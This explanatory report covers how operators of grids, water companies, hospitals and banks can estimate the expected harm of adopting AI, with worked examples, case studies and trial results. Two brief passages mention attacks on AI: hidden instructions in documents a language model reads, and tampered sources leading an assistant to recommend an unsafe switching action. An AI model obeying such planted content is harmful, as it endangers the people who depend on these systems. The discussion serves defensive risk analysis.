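# Estimating the expected harm of adopting AI in critical systems

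## What does the expected harm of adopting AI mean?

Power grids, hospitals, banks and water supplies are critical systems because their failure can cause deaths, large losses or the interruption of an essential service. Many of the organisations that run them, called operators here, have adopted artificial intelligence (AI) or are considering it. The operator is responsible for the system's outcomes and is distinct from the supplier that provides the AI. Before adopting an AI system, an operator needs some idea of how much harm to expect. Expected harm is a number for this: the average harm over a stated period, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. It helps the operator decide whether to adopt the AI once it is compared with the harm expected without the AI.

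TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has put an AI assistant named GridOptions into its control room. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how it works. In the evening, staff check whether the forecast generation and demand will overload any line the next day. If so, they can reconfigure substations to reroute power, but there are too many possible combinations to work through by hand. GridOptions computes the power flows for a range of switching plans and displays the plans side by side, with the hours in which each would leave a line overloaded. Staff make the final choice. The developers report that fairly simple plans can often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20%, though they left a detailed analysis of many congested days to a later article. The first version covers nine substations in one part of the grid.

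### Failure, hazard, harm and severity

Suppose that one evening such an assistant presents a plan as safe when it would overload a line the next afternoon. This is a failure, which means an output or action that departs from what the operator requires of the system. A hazard is a source of danger, and it exists whether or not anyone makes a mistake. Here the hazard is congestion on the lines, which can set off cascading failures and end in a large blackout, as Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. Harm is the loss that people, organisations or the public then suffer, such as a day's lost production or an injury at a dark road junction. Severity is the size of the harm in a stated unit, such as money, injuries or hours without electricity.

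A failure does not always lead to harm. The staff may spot the bad plan and reject it, or the next day may be less windy than forecast and the line never overloads. Harm can also occur without a failure. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposal for evaluating AI systems that has not yet been empirically validated, distinguishes two ways this happens: misuse, where someone uses the system for a purpose its operator never intended, and behaviour that meets every requirement but still does damage. For example, the first version of GridOptions does not optimise for voltage deviations, which its developers list as a possible extension. A tool like this could meet all its objectives and still recommend a plan with a voltage problem.

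*AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, by the US research organisation RAND, describes simulations in which a grid's performance slipped as more of its operators gained AI, because those without AI struggled to respond to the others' unexpected moves. This could happen without any tool malfunctioning, so an estimate that counted only failures would miss such losses.

### Risk as three questions

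The standard way to organise all this comes from nuclear safety and neighbouring fields. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that a risk analysis answers three questions:

1. What can happen?
2. How likely is it?
3. If it does happen, what are the consequences?

Each answer forms a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*) of a scenario, its probability and its consequence, and the risk is the complete set of triplets. Without the probabilities, the set describes only the hazard. Later work has kept this structure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from it and also cites the international safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

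Expected harm condenses the list into one figure. The analyst multiplies the severity of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

expected harm = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*x*ₙ

Take a water company that considers an AI system for scheduling its pumps. The figures are invented, and at most one of two bad outcomes can occur in a year. A burst main costs €200,000 and has a probability of 0.10. A day without water for a whole town costs €20 million and has a probability of 0.002. The expected harm is

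0.10 × €200,000 + 0.002 × €20,000,000 = €20,000 + €40,000 = €60,000 per year.

The €60,000 figure is an average over many years. About nine years in ten pass without any loss, and no actual year costs €60,000. The rarer outcome accounts for two thirds of the average.

A meaningful sum must meet four conditions. The analyst has to state the period, because the result is in euros per year, not euros, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* points out. The analyst also needs to know the exposure, the number of occasions in that period on which a failure could occur. A tool that staff consult every evening has about 365 a year. Each loss must be counted only once, so a factory's lost production cannot appear under both "blackout" and "economic damage". Finally, all severities in one sum must share a unit. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) allows severity to mean financial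 loss, patient harm or downtime, depending on the application. An operator who does not want to put a price on injuries can keep separate sums for money and injuries. Srivastava goes further and rules out turning rankings such as "high" or "severe" into numbers and averaging them.

### The comparison with the baseline

The water company can conclude little from the €60,000 until it knows the baseline, which is the expected harm over the same period if it keeps running its pumps without the AI. Suppose that under the present arrangement the probability of a burst main is 0.25 and the probability of a town losing its water supply is 0.001.

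| Outcome in one year | Severity | Probability with the AI | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst main | €200,000 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Town without water for a day | €20 million | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| **Expected harm** | | **€60,000** | **€70,000** |

The difference relevant to the decision is €60,000 − €70,000 = −€10,000 a year. Srivastava calls this the incremental loss, which can be negative, as it is here. Adoption would lower the expected harm even though it would double the chance that a town loses its water. This is one reason why we can't judge whether a risk is acceptable from an average alone.

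Not adopting AI is therefore a choice with its own risk. Kaplan and Garrick made this point to critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large US analysis of nuclear accidents, who said they could never trust its result because no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that premise, but replied that any alternative to building reactors would need a risk analysis too, which would also be incomplete. They proposed adding a category for "other" scenarios and estimating its probability from the fact that none of them had happened yet. Their reply is sound, but for AI the two sides of the comparison are unlikely to be equally well known. Decades of operation without a certain kind of accident are decent evidence about the old arrangement, whereas a few months of operation are weak evidence about a new one, so the allowance for unforeseen scenarios should usually be wider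 on the AI side.

The baseline takes work to establish. In a grid control room, it includes everything that busy people overlook. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe engineers who explore remedies for congested lines by hand, guided by experience and simulations, with few automated aids. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* reports that staff at Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, had all the necessary data but often lacked the time to analyse it fully. Steiner writes for the company and has a product to promote, so the baseline still needs to be measured, though the remark is a reason to do so.

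Past records can also mislead. Viebahn and colleagues report that new solar parks have brought unfamiliar flow patterns to the Dutch grid and that staff now run it closer to its limits. Last year's outages may therefore understate the outages to expect next year without the AI. A simple before-and-after comparison can err in the other direction, since a mild winter could make a useless tool look effective. Srivastava asks for a study design that supports causal conclusions before anyone attributes the difference to the AI.

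Benefits should be counted separately from harm, because the two are easy to mix up. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use "risk" to mean only the likelihood and severity of harm, and consider benefits when deciding how much risk is acceptable. If the AI prevents burst mains, the fall from 0.25 to 0.10 already includes that effect, so adding it as a benefit would count it twice. If the pumps also use less electricity, that is a benefit in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't reduce the harm to a town that loses its water.

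Most published figures on grid tools measure savings rather than outages. NESO, the body that operates Britain's electricity system, found that 13 transmission operators had tools for reconfiguring grids in partial development or operation, with evidence of cost reductions of up to $100 million. An operator could use that figure in a business case, but it doesn't measure how often outages occur.

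### The configured system and its safeguards

An operator always adopts a model as part of a configured system, which also includes the prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and users in one deployment. The same model can do much more harm in one configuration than in another.

GridOptions' algorithms can generate new switching plans every day, but TenneT did not use them that way in the first deployment because the computation took too long and unfamiliar plans every evening could have overloaded the staff. Instead, the tool evaluated a fixed shortlist of plans each day. The developers intended to update the shortlist perhaps once a month, after discussing new plans with the staff, so a bad plan could appear on the screen only if nobody caught it in that discussion. If TenneT let the algorithms propose new plans daily, this check would disappear even though the algorithms had not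 changed.

Swissgrid first offered its control room a decision-support tool for buying control energy, the reserve power that keeps generation and consumption in balance, but the staff hardly used it. Steiner writes that between January and May 2025 the company turned the tool into an autopilot that selects and activates the energy automatically while staff keep an overview. Even if the model had stayed the same, the exposure would have risen steeply, and staff would no longer decide whether to act on each output.

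A safeguard is a measure that prevents a failure, stops it from causing harm or limits the harm. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of crossing an ocean, where the hazard is the same for everyone but the risk is great in a rowing boat and small aboard the *Queen Elizabeth*. They add that more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes, but never zero. The safeguards for GridOptions include staff judgement and a second calculation, in which the simulator TenneT uses in normal operations recomputes every plan on the list and tests what would happen if any single element of the grid failed.

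Inherent risk is the risk before counting the effect of any safeguards, and residual risk is what remains with them in place. The operator can use the inherent figure to see how much depends on the safeguards working, and uses the residual figure to calculate the expected harm with the AI. Srivastava would count a safeguard only if tests have shown that it works, and would record the residual risk as an upper limit or as "unknown", never silently treating it as zero. This rule is demanding, but an operator who assumes that staff are attentive without testing their attention is in effect making up one of the numbers in the estimate.

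The operator needs to know both the residual risk and the baseline, because the residual risk alone doesn't show whether adopting AI would increase or reduce the risk. Article 9(5) of the European Union's AI Act, which Koessler and colleagues quote, also requires high-risk AI systems to have an acceptable residual risk. Risk acceptance is the recorded decision to operate with a stated residual risk, made by someone with the authority to do so.

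### Model-to-outcome pathways

An expected harm of €60,000 a year is only as good as the reasoning behind it. A model-to-outcome pathway sets that reasoning out. It is a chain of causes from a model's behaviour to a harm, in which a reader can trace every link and number to its evidence. One pathway for a control-room assistant has five links:

| Link | What happens | Where a number could come from |
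|---|---|---|
| Model | The assistant presents an unsafe plan as safe | Checks of past plans against real-time grid data |
| People | Staff accept the plan | Control-room logs; exercises with deliberate errors |
| Trigger | A line fails while the plan is in force | Outage records |
| Network | Other lines overload and disconnect | Grid simulations |
| Outcome | Customers lose supply for some hours | Records of past restorations |

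Touzet and colleagues divide this work into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from hazard to harm, and risk estimation, which assigns likelihoods and severities to those steps. They argue that each needs the other, because numbers alone leave out whatever nobody happened to measure, and a scenario must be quantified before it can support a trade-off. In their terms, a model's score on a capability test is an input to such a causal chain, and the output has to be in units of harm and likelihood.

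A pathway is traceable if it meets three conditions. The record includes every link, even those that seem obvious, such as the line failure in the third row. It gives a source for each number, which can be an expert's guess if labelled as one. And a reader can change one assumption and see the result change. Suppose the estimate assumes that staff reject nine bad plans in ten, but a shift leader thinks they reject five. With the shift leader's figure, five times as many bad plans get through, so the expected harm along this pathway is five times as large if everything else stays the same. The shift leader and the analyst can then see that they disagree about the rejection rate, and an exercise in the control room could settle it.

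A traceable estimate can still be wrong, but its record makes it possible to find the error. Srivastava concedes that a record can satisfy all of his rules and still describe an unsafe system if the tests behind it were poor. Operators are still some way from having such records. In 2025, Leyli-abadi and colleagues listed a comprehensive risk assessment of GridOptions, which was already in use in a control room, as a first step still to be taken.

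### Which harms count

The estimate covers harm from the AI that the operator itself adopts, whoever suffers it. It includes all the harm from a blackout that spreads to a neighbouring network, as well as customers' losses that don't appear in the operator's accounts. If several operators rely on the same model or supplier, one defect can make all of them fail at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Each operator's estimate should therefore allow for the possibility that its neighbours can't help.

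The expected harm also includes harm from attacks that adopting AI makes possible. RAND notes that any new technology is a new target for cyberattacks. An intruder might feed false forecasts to a control-room assistant, or hide instructions in a document that a language model reads. Neither attack would be possible without the AI system, so harm from either counts on the AI side of the comparison.

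The expected harm of adopting AI includes harm from attacks that criminals or states carry out with their own AI only to the extent that adoption changes that harm. A gang that uses a language model to write convincing emails to control-room staff will send them whether or not the control room has an AI assistant, so the resulting harm is part of the baseline. But if the assistant needs a new connection to its supplier's servers and the gang can get in that way, the estimate should include the increase in successful attacks. It should also include any decrease if the same project replaces an old and vulnerable computer.

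## What do operators of critical systems need to know before they adopt AI?

### How far AI has entered critical infrastructure

Operators increasingly use AI in their core operations as well as in their offices. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the US think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They expect it to displace human labour gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse a mistake. They see this as a repeat of the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with.

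Identifying exactly where AI is used is harder, even for regulators. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their AI twice a year. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) lists inspections, outage modelling and customer service among the growing uses. A month later, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and the state's consumer counsel petitioned for a review of AI use by utilities there. Tong's office knew that the state's utilities used AI, but the extent was not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). Keller's *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (2026) reports that the petition relied partly on what two utility groups, Avangrid and Eversource, had said about adopting AI tools.

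Public announcements don't supply the missing information, because they mix tools in daily use with tools on trial. For example, MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026) quotes an official at Argonne National Laboratory on a grid model that computes 4,000 times faster than most utilities can, but the model reached that speed in demonstration projects.

An operator may also have AI that it never decided to adopt. Some operational technology (the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment) now comes with AI built in, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from six other countries. Staff may also consult public chatbots about faults without telling anyone, which *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026),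 a review by Australia's national science agency, calls shadow AI. The operator therefore needs an inventory of the AI already in use before it can estimate the expected harm.

### Advice and action

An advisory system gives a person a forecast, a warning or a recommendation. An acting system changes the state of equipment or moves money without waiting for a person. TenneT's GridOptions is advisory, while Swissgrid's autopilot for control energy is an acting system. A bank's fraud model is advisory if it flags a payment for a clerk, but acting if it blocks the payment itself.

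CISA and its partners urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. They also say that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions in operational technology. According to them, critical infrastructure operators typically use these models in their business offices and use simpler predictive models closer to the equipment.

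Letting an AI system act instead of only advise also raises the exposure. A system that adjusts pumps every 15 minutes can fail on 35,040 occasions a year, compared with 365 for one that proposes a schedule every evening. At the same failure rate per occasion, the water company would see 96 times as many failures.

An AI tool that only gives advice can still cause serious damage. Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario in which a grid operator uses a supplier's assistant that searches manuals and incident records. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. A tired, rushed engineer accepts it, which puts more stress on neighbouring systems. The scenario is invented, but it is a reason not to assume that an advisory tool has zero risk just because a person makes the final decision.

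### The decisions and their questions

An operator has six decisions to make, and each needs at least one number.

| Decision | Question that needs a quantitative answer |
|---|---|
| Whether to adopt | How many more or fewer harmful events a year would there be than without the AI? |
| Which product | How much harm would each product lead to in this operator's own setting, including during an outage at the supplier? |
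| Which permissions | What is the worst credible event if the AI acts alone, and how quickly could it unfold? |
| Which safeguards | Which safeguard removes the most harm for the money? |
| Who accepts the residual risk | How much harm remains, how uncertain is the figure and who would suffer the harm? |
| When to restrict or withdraw the AI | Which measurement should trigger the change, and how long would staff need to recover by hand? |

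The water company from the previous section can already answer the question about harmful events. Its AI would prevent an average of 0.15 burst mains a year, or three in 20 years, but cause one more town-wide loss of water in 1,000 years. CISA and its partners also ask operators to consider whether an established technology would do the job. Suppose that ordinary scheduling software would lower the yearly probability of a burst main from 0.25 to 0.12 and leave that of a town-wide loss of water at 0.001. The expected harm would then be €24,000 + €20,000 = €44,000 a year, compared with €60,000 with the AI and €70,000 under the present arrangement.

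To choose a product, the company needs to know what happens when the supplier's service stops. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. That could mean 525 one-minute interruptions that nobody would notice, or a single outage of nearly nine hours, so the length of the longest credible outage is more useful than the percentage. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI depends on data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. A blackout could therefore cut off a cloud-based assistant just when the control room needs it, so the company can't calculate the chance of a blackout and the loss of the assistant happening together by multiplying their separate probabilities.

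The worst credible event is the most severe outcome for which an analyst can describe a plausible chain of causes, however rare. It matters most when the operator sets permissions, because permissions can limit severity as well as probability. If the AI controls every pump, it could cut off water to the whole town, at a cost of €20 million. If it controls only the pumps for one tenth of the town, and that district's supply is separate, the loss falls to roughly €2 million. Thapa and colleagues call this approach bounded deployment. The operator limits the AI's authority, its connections and how far its mistakes can spread, and keeps a way to undo its actions. How strict these limits should be depends on the task. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) outline four modes of human oversight and match them to sectors by the complexity of the task, the level of risk and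 the severity of the consequences. They argue for limits on autonomy because AI that handles ordinary statistical uncertainty well can struggle with cascading failures and crises unlike anything in its training.

Comparing safeguards by value for money takes a little arithmetic. Of the water company's €60,000, the town-wide loss of water accounts for €40,000 and burst mains for €20,000. Suppose the company can buy any of three safeguards:

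| Safeguard | Cost per year | Effect | Harm removed per year | Harm removed per euro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir alarm | €4,000 | Halves the risk to the town | €20,000 | €5 |
| Standby engineer | €10,000 | Cuts the risk to the town by three quarters | €30,000 | €3 |
| Pressure limiter | €5,000 | Halves the risk of burst mains | €10,000 | €2 |

The alarm is the best buy, but once the company has installed it, only €20,000 of expected harm to the town remains. The engineer would then remove at most €15,000, or €1.50 of harm per euro spent, so the pressure limiter is the better next purchase. The engineer may remove even less if he or she relies on the same alarm to know when to act. The company therefore has to recalculate after each purchase instead of working down the original list.

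Someone then has to accept the harm that remains. Who should sign depends partly on the average harm and the severity of the worst event. For example, a pump-station manager may have the authority to accept an occasional burst main but not the loss of a town's water.

The company can also use the estimate to decide when to withdraw the AI. If the figure for burst mains stays at €20,000, the AI loses its advantage over the present arrangement once the yearly probability of a town-wide loss reaches 0.0025, which makes the expected harm from such losses €50,000 a year (0.0025 × €20 million). The company could not check this probability by counting town-wide losses, since it would expect only one in 400 years. It has to monitor a more frequent event that tends to precede them, such as a reservoir falling below a set level.

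An operator can safely withdraw an AI system only if staff can take over its work. Suppose a water company's AI service fails for a day and the reservoirs hold enough water for 12 hours. If staff regain control of the pumps in two hours, nobody goes without water, but if years of relying on the AI have left them out of practice and they need 15 hours, the town goes without water for three hours. CISA and its partners warn of this loss of manual skills. A company can measure its recovery time by switching the AI off in an exercise and timing how long staff take to regain control.

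### How the answers differ between sectors

The same questions lead to different units and different worst cases in each kind of organisation. The table gives typical examples.

| Operator | Useful units of harm | A worst credible event | What staff can fall back on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operator | Customer-hours without electricity; injuries | A blackout that spreads across a region | Existing simulations and rehearsed procedures, often with only minutes to act |
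| Hospital | Deaths; injuries; hours of delayed treatment | A wrong setting that harms many patients before anyone notices | Clinicians' own judgement and paper records, at a slower pace |
| Bank | Money lost; customers unable to pay | Days without payments or withdrawals | Older software, because staff can't check millions of payments by hand |
| Water company | Customer-hours without water; cases of illness | Unsafe water reaching a whole town | Manual control of pumps and treatment, with some time in hand from stored water |

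Operators differ widely in exposure, meaning how often they use the AI. If an AI makes one serious error in 10,000 uses, a bank that applies it to five million payments a day would average 500 errors a day. A hospital that applies it to 40,000 patients a year would average four errors a year, and a control room that consults it once each evening would average one in about 27 years. The bank can measure its error rate within a day and refund most of the victims. The control room may never observe an error, but if it does, the first one could cause a blackout.

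Pendleton and colleagues contrast a failed model at a bank, which might send someone an unneeded fraud alert, with a failed control system at a utility, which might cut off power or water. The contrast is fair for those two examples, but it reflects the kind of use as much as the sector. An AI that halted a large bank's payments for a day could do more harm than one that led a utility to replace a generator part too early. An operator shouldn't assume that a use is low-risk because of its industry.

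### What boards, engineers, regulators and insurers need

People inside and outside the organisation need different parts of the estimate. A board has to decide whether to go ahead, so it needs the comparison with the baseline, the range of uncertainty and the worst credible event, especially if that event could bankrupt the company. A safety engineer can do little with these totals and needs the estimates for each step that leads to harm: how often the AI proposes an unsafe setting, how often staff catch it, and how many minutes pass before a tank overflows or a line overheats.

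A regulator is concerned with harm to the public, whoever pays for it, and needs figures it can compare across companies. So far regulators are asking for more basic information. WSHU reports that the Connecticut petition seeks details of each AI system, the level of human oversight, the rules for its use and the outside suppliers involved. This inventory doesn't estimate harm, but it could reveal that most of a state's utilities depend on the same supplier, which no single utility can see.

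For an insurer, operators' dependence on a shared supplier can matter more than the average number of claims. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators, each with a 1% chance of a claim in any year. If their failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and price its policies to match. If every claim would come from a fault at one supplier they all share, it can expect no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other. The average is still ten a year, but only an insurer with very large reserves could survive 1,000 claims at once. Premiums also reflect only the losses the policy covers, so a low premium doesn't mean that the harm to the public is low.

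### Costs that fall on others

An operator rarely pays for all the harm it causes. When a town's water supply fails, the water company pays for repairs and perhaps some compensation, but restaurants lose a day's trade and parents miss work. About 80% of the owners and operators of US critical infrastructure are private companies, according to OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. These companies' accounts leave out most of what their customers lose.

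This can distort the decision to adopt AI. Suppose the water company bears the full €200,000 cost of a burst main but only €2 million of the €20 million cost of a town-wide loss, with its customers bearing the other €18 million.

| Expected harm per year | With the AI | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the company | €24,000 | €52,000 | −€28,000 |
| To its customers | €36,000 | €18,000 | +€18,000 |
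| **Total** | **€60,000** | **€70,000** | **−€10,000** |

The AI reduces the total harm while shifting harm from the company to its customers. Suppose the AI is slightly worse than the company thought, and the yearly probability of a town-wide loss is 0.003 instead of 0.002. The total rises to €80,000, so adoption does more harm than good. Yet the company's share is only €26,000, half of what it would bear without the AI. A board that looked only at the company's losses would approve the system in both cases. The estimate should therefore show the operator's share and everyone else's separately, and the decision to adopt should use the total. Compensation rules and fines can bring the company's interest closer to the public's, but only for losses that someone can trace to the company.

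Harm that spreads to other organisations is also the least studied. Of the 226 sources in Thapa and colleagues' review, 157 covered new capabilities for attack and defence, and only 23 covered the spread of failures between systems. They call the evidence of this spread comparatively sparse because it is hard to observe and validate.

### What official guidance asks operators to establish

US guidance on these questions began by dividing responsibilities. A 2023 executive order had told the federal agencies that oversee each sector to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In November 2024, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a framework of roles for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector. *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical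 Infrastructure* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, says the framework focuses on identifying AI-related risks and guiding their management. The framework was voluntary and covered all sixteen US critical infrastructure sectors, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted DHS roles and responsibilities framework for Artificial Intelligence in critical infrastructure*.

Clear roles help when something goes wrong and the supplier and the operator blame each other. But an operator that has to identify and manage the risks of AI must also judge which risks are large enough to deal with first, and it can't do that from a list of roles alone.

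The guidance that CISA and its partners issued in December 2025 is more specific about what an operator should establish. It covers most of the six decisions:

- Before adoption, the operator should compare the AI with other technologies on security, performance, complexity, cost and safety.
- When choosing a product, it should ask the supplier whether the AI can run on site without a constant internet connection and whether the operator can switch AI features off.
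- It should limit active control by AI without a person involved, and test the system away from live equipment first.
- It should keep an inventory of AI components and of everything that relies on them.
- It should set thresholds at which it returns to non-AI systems, and plan how to bypass or replace the AI.

The agencies' definition of AI risk also combines probability with severity, and it includes harm to others in the wider ecosystem around the organisation. But the agencies do not explain how to calculate probability or severity. They advise operators to move to live equipment after "sufficient testing", without explaining how to work out how much is sufficient or how to set the threshold for returning to a non-AI system. Some of this is unavoidable in a document for every sector, since the right threshold for a dam would be wrong for a traffic system, but a general method could still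 help operators work out their own numbers.

Their own example, a fictional assessment of an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, shows the difficulty. It sets precise targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in the equipment's overall effectiveness, but it treats harm much more loosely. The only risk listed is that staff might replace equipment too early, with no estimate of its probability or cost. Failures that the AI misses are not listed, and the only standard for false alarms is that they should be "rare".

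Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of true ones. Suppose a company has 100 generators, checks each one monthly and normally sees two failures a year. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, its 1,200 checks produce about 12 false alarms a year. Even if the AI catches both real failures, six alarms in seven are false. If each false alarm costs €500 for an inspection and each prevented failure saves €100,000, the false alarms cost €6,000 a year and the AI saves €200,000, so the company should accept them. If each alarm instead means shutting down a generator at a cost of €20,000, the false alarms cost €240,000 and the AI does more harm than good. The company therefore can't decide whether a 1% false-alarm rate is low enough until it knows what staff will do in response to each alarm.

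## Why do tests of AI models not answer the operator's questions?

### What a benchmark score measures

A test can supply a figure like the generator company's false-alarm rate. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with agreed answers, and the score is usually the percentage that the AI gets right. MedQA, for example, takes its questions from medical licensing exams, and a model that scores 90% has answered nine in ten of them correctly under the conditions of the test.

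To get from that score to an expected harm, an operator also needs to know:

- its own mix of cases, which may differ from the mix in the test
- its users, who decide what to ask and whether to follow the answer
- the AI's permissions
- the safeguards
- the exposure
- the severity of each kind of error.

A supplier can't answer the operator's questions from the model alone, because the answers depend on the operator's own organisation. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, also warn that tests of a model's capabilities cannot measure risk by themselves. They found little guidance on how to use the results in a wider risk model.

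### Same error rate, different harm

Suppose a hospital's telephone advice line takes 10,000 calls a year, of which 500 are emergencies, and callers always follow the advice. The hospital is comparing two AI systems that decide how urgently each caller needs care. Each system gets 300 calls wrong, an error rate of 3%. A needless trip to the emergency department costs €200, while telling someone with an emergency to wait causes €20,000 of harm on average. These figures are invented.

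| Errors in one year | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine callers sent to the emergency department | 290 | 200 |
| Emergency callers told to wait | 10 | 100 |
| **Expected harm** | **€258,000** | **€2,040,000** |

System B would cause almost eight times as much harm. The error rate doesn't show this difference because it counts every error equally. It also depends on the mix of cases in the test. The two systems tie only because one call in 20 is an emergency. System A misses 2% of emergencies and System B misses 20%, so if half the cases in a benchmark were emergencies, their error rates would be about 2.5% and 11%.

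Real models also do better on some kinds of case than on others. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 60 written medical cases. When the models replied in their own words to messages written in a patient's style, they chose an acceptable level of urgency 78.7% of the time. The figure was 84.7% for cases with objective data, such as laboratory results, and 72.6% for cases with symptoms alone. Most errors on cases with objective data overstated the urgency, while errors on symptom-only cases understated it slightly more often than they overstated it. An advice line whose callers can describe only their symptoms should therefore expect worse results than the average score.

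### What happens when people use the model

The hospital example assumes that callers describe their symptoms fully and then follow the advice they are given. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used an Oxford-led randomised trial of 1,298 adults in the UK to test what people actually do.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. In one scenario, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends (University of Oxford, 2026). Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each scenario. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine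 or a trusted website. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Task | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Choose the right level of care | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People in the control group chose the right level of care about as often as those with a model, and they were better at naming a relevant condition.

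The transcripts show where the accuracy was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, partly because people left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Many participants then failed to pick out the right suggestion from those the model had offered. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

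Doctors normally ask questions to fill in missing details. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final diagnosis. A benchmark that supplies a complete history does not test how well a model can gather one.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted their results. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, and their results for each scenario only weakly predicted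 those of real people.

*Nature Medicine* published the trial in February 2026, but the data date from August to October 2024 and all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better too. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, without the fear or pain of a real illness. An operator shouldn't use the trial's percentages for a current product, but the trial is good evidence that a model's high score when tested alone is a poor guide to how well the public will do with it.

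Other users may do much better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, in which those with a language model identified the top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students' medical training may have helped them ask better questions and judge the answers. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes the evidence for qualified clinicians as "limited and mixed". A hospital therefore needs results from people whose training is similar to that of its own users.

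### From better advice to better outcomes

Good advice to trained staff may have little effect on outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at 16 Kenyan clinics with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who practise after a three-year diploma. The researchers randomly gave 52 of the officers an AI tool that commented on their notes as they wrote. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits found that officers with the tool more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the results favoured the AI group but were also compatible with no effect.

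One possible reason is that staff often didn't follow the advice. The experts examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers fully followed 20% of the warnings, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. In the experts' view, 72% of these decisions were unjustified. An operator that relies on staff to reject bad advice should also measure how much good advice they reject.

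Automation can raise the exposure without any change to the model, as with Swissgrid's autopilot. The Kenyan clinics handled more than 1,000 visits a day, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Clinicians had to click a button to use an early version of the tool, and did so in about 60% of visits, but the version in the trial ran automatically. If every clinician had the automatic version, the number of occasions for an error would rise from about 600 to 1,000 a day.

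A test of the model alone also misses the rest of the configured system. Neumann and Singh's *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* gives the hypothetical example of a workplace support chatbot. An employee tells the chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a second AI service classifies the case as a crisis. The company then files a formal report about someone who was briefly stressed, even though each component might have passed its own test.

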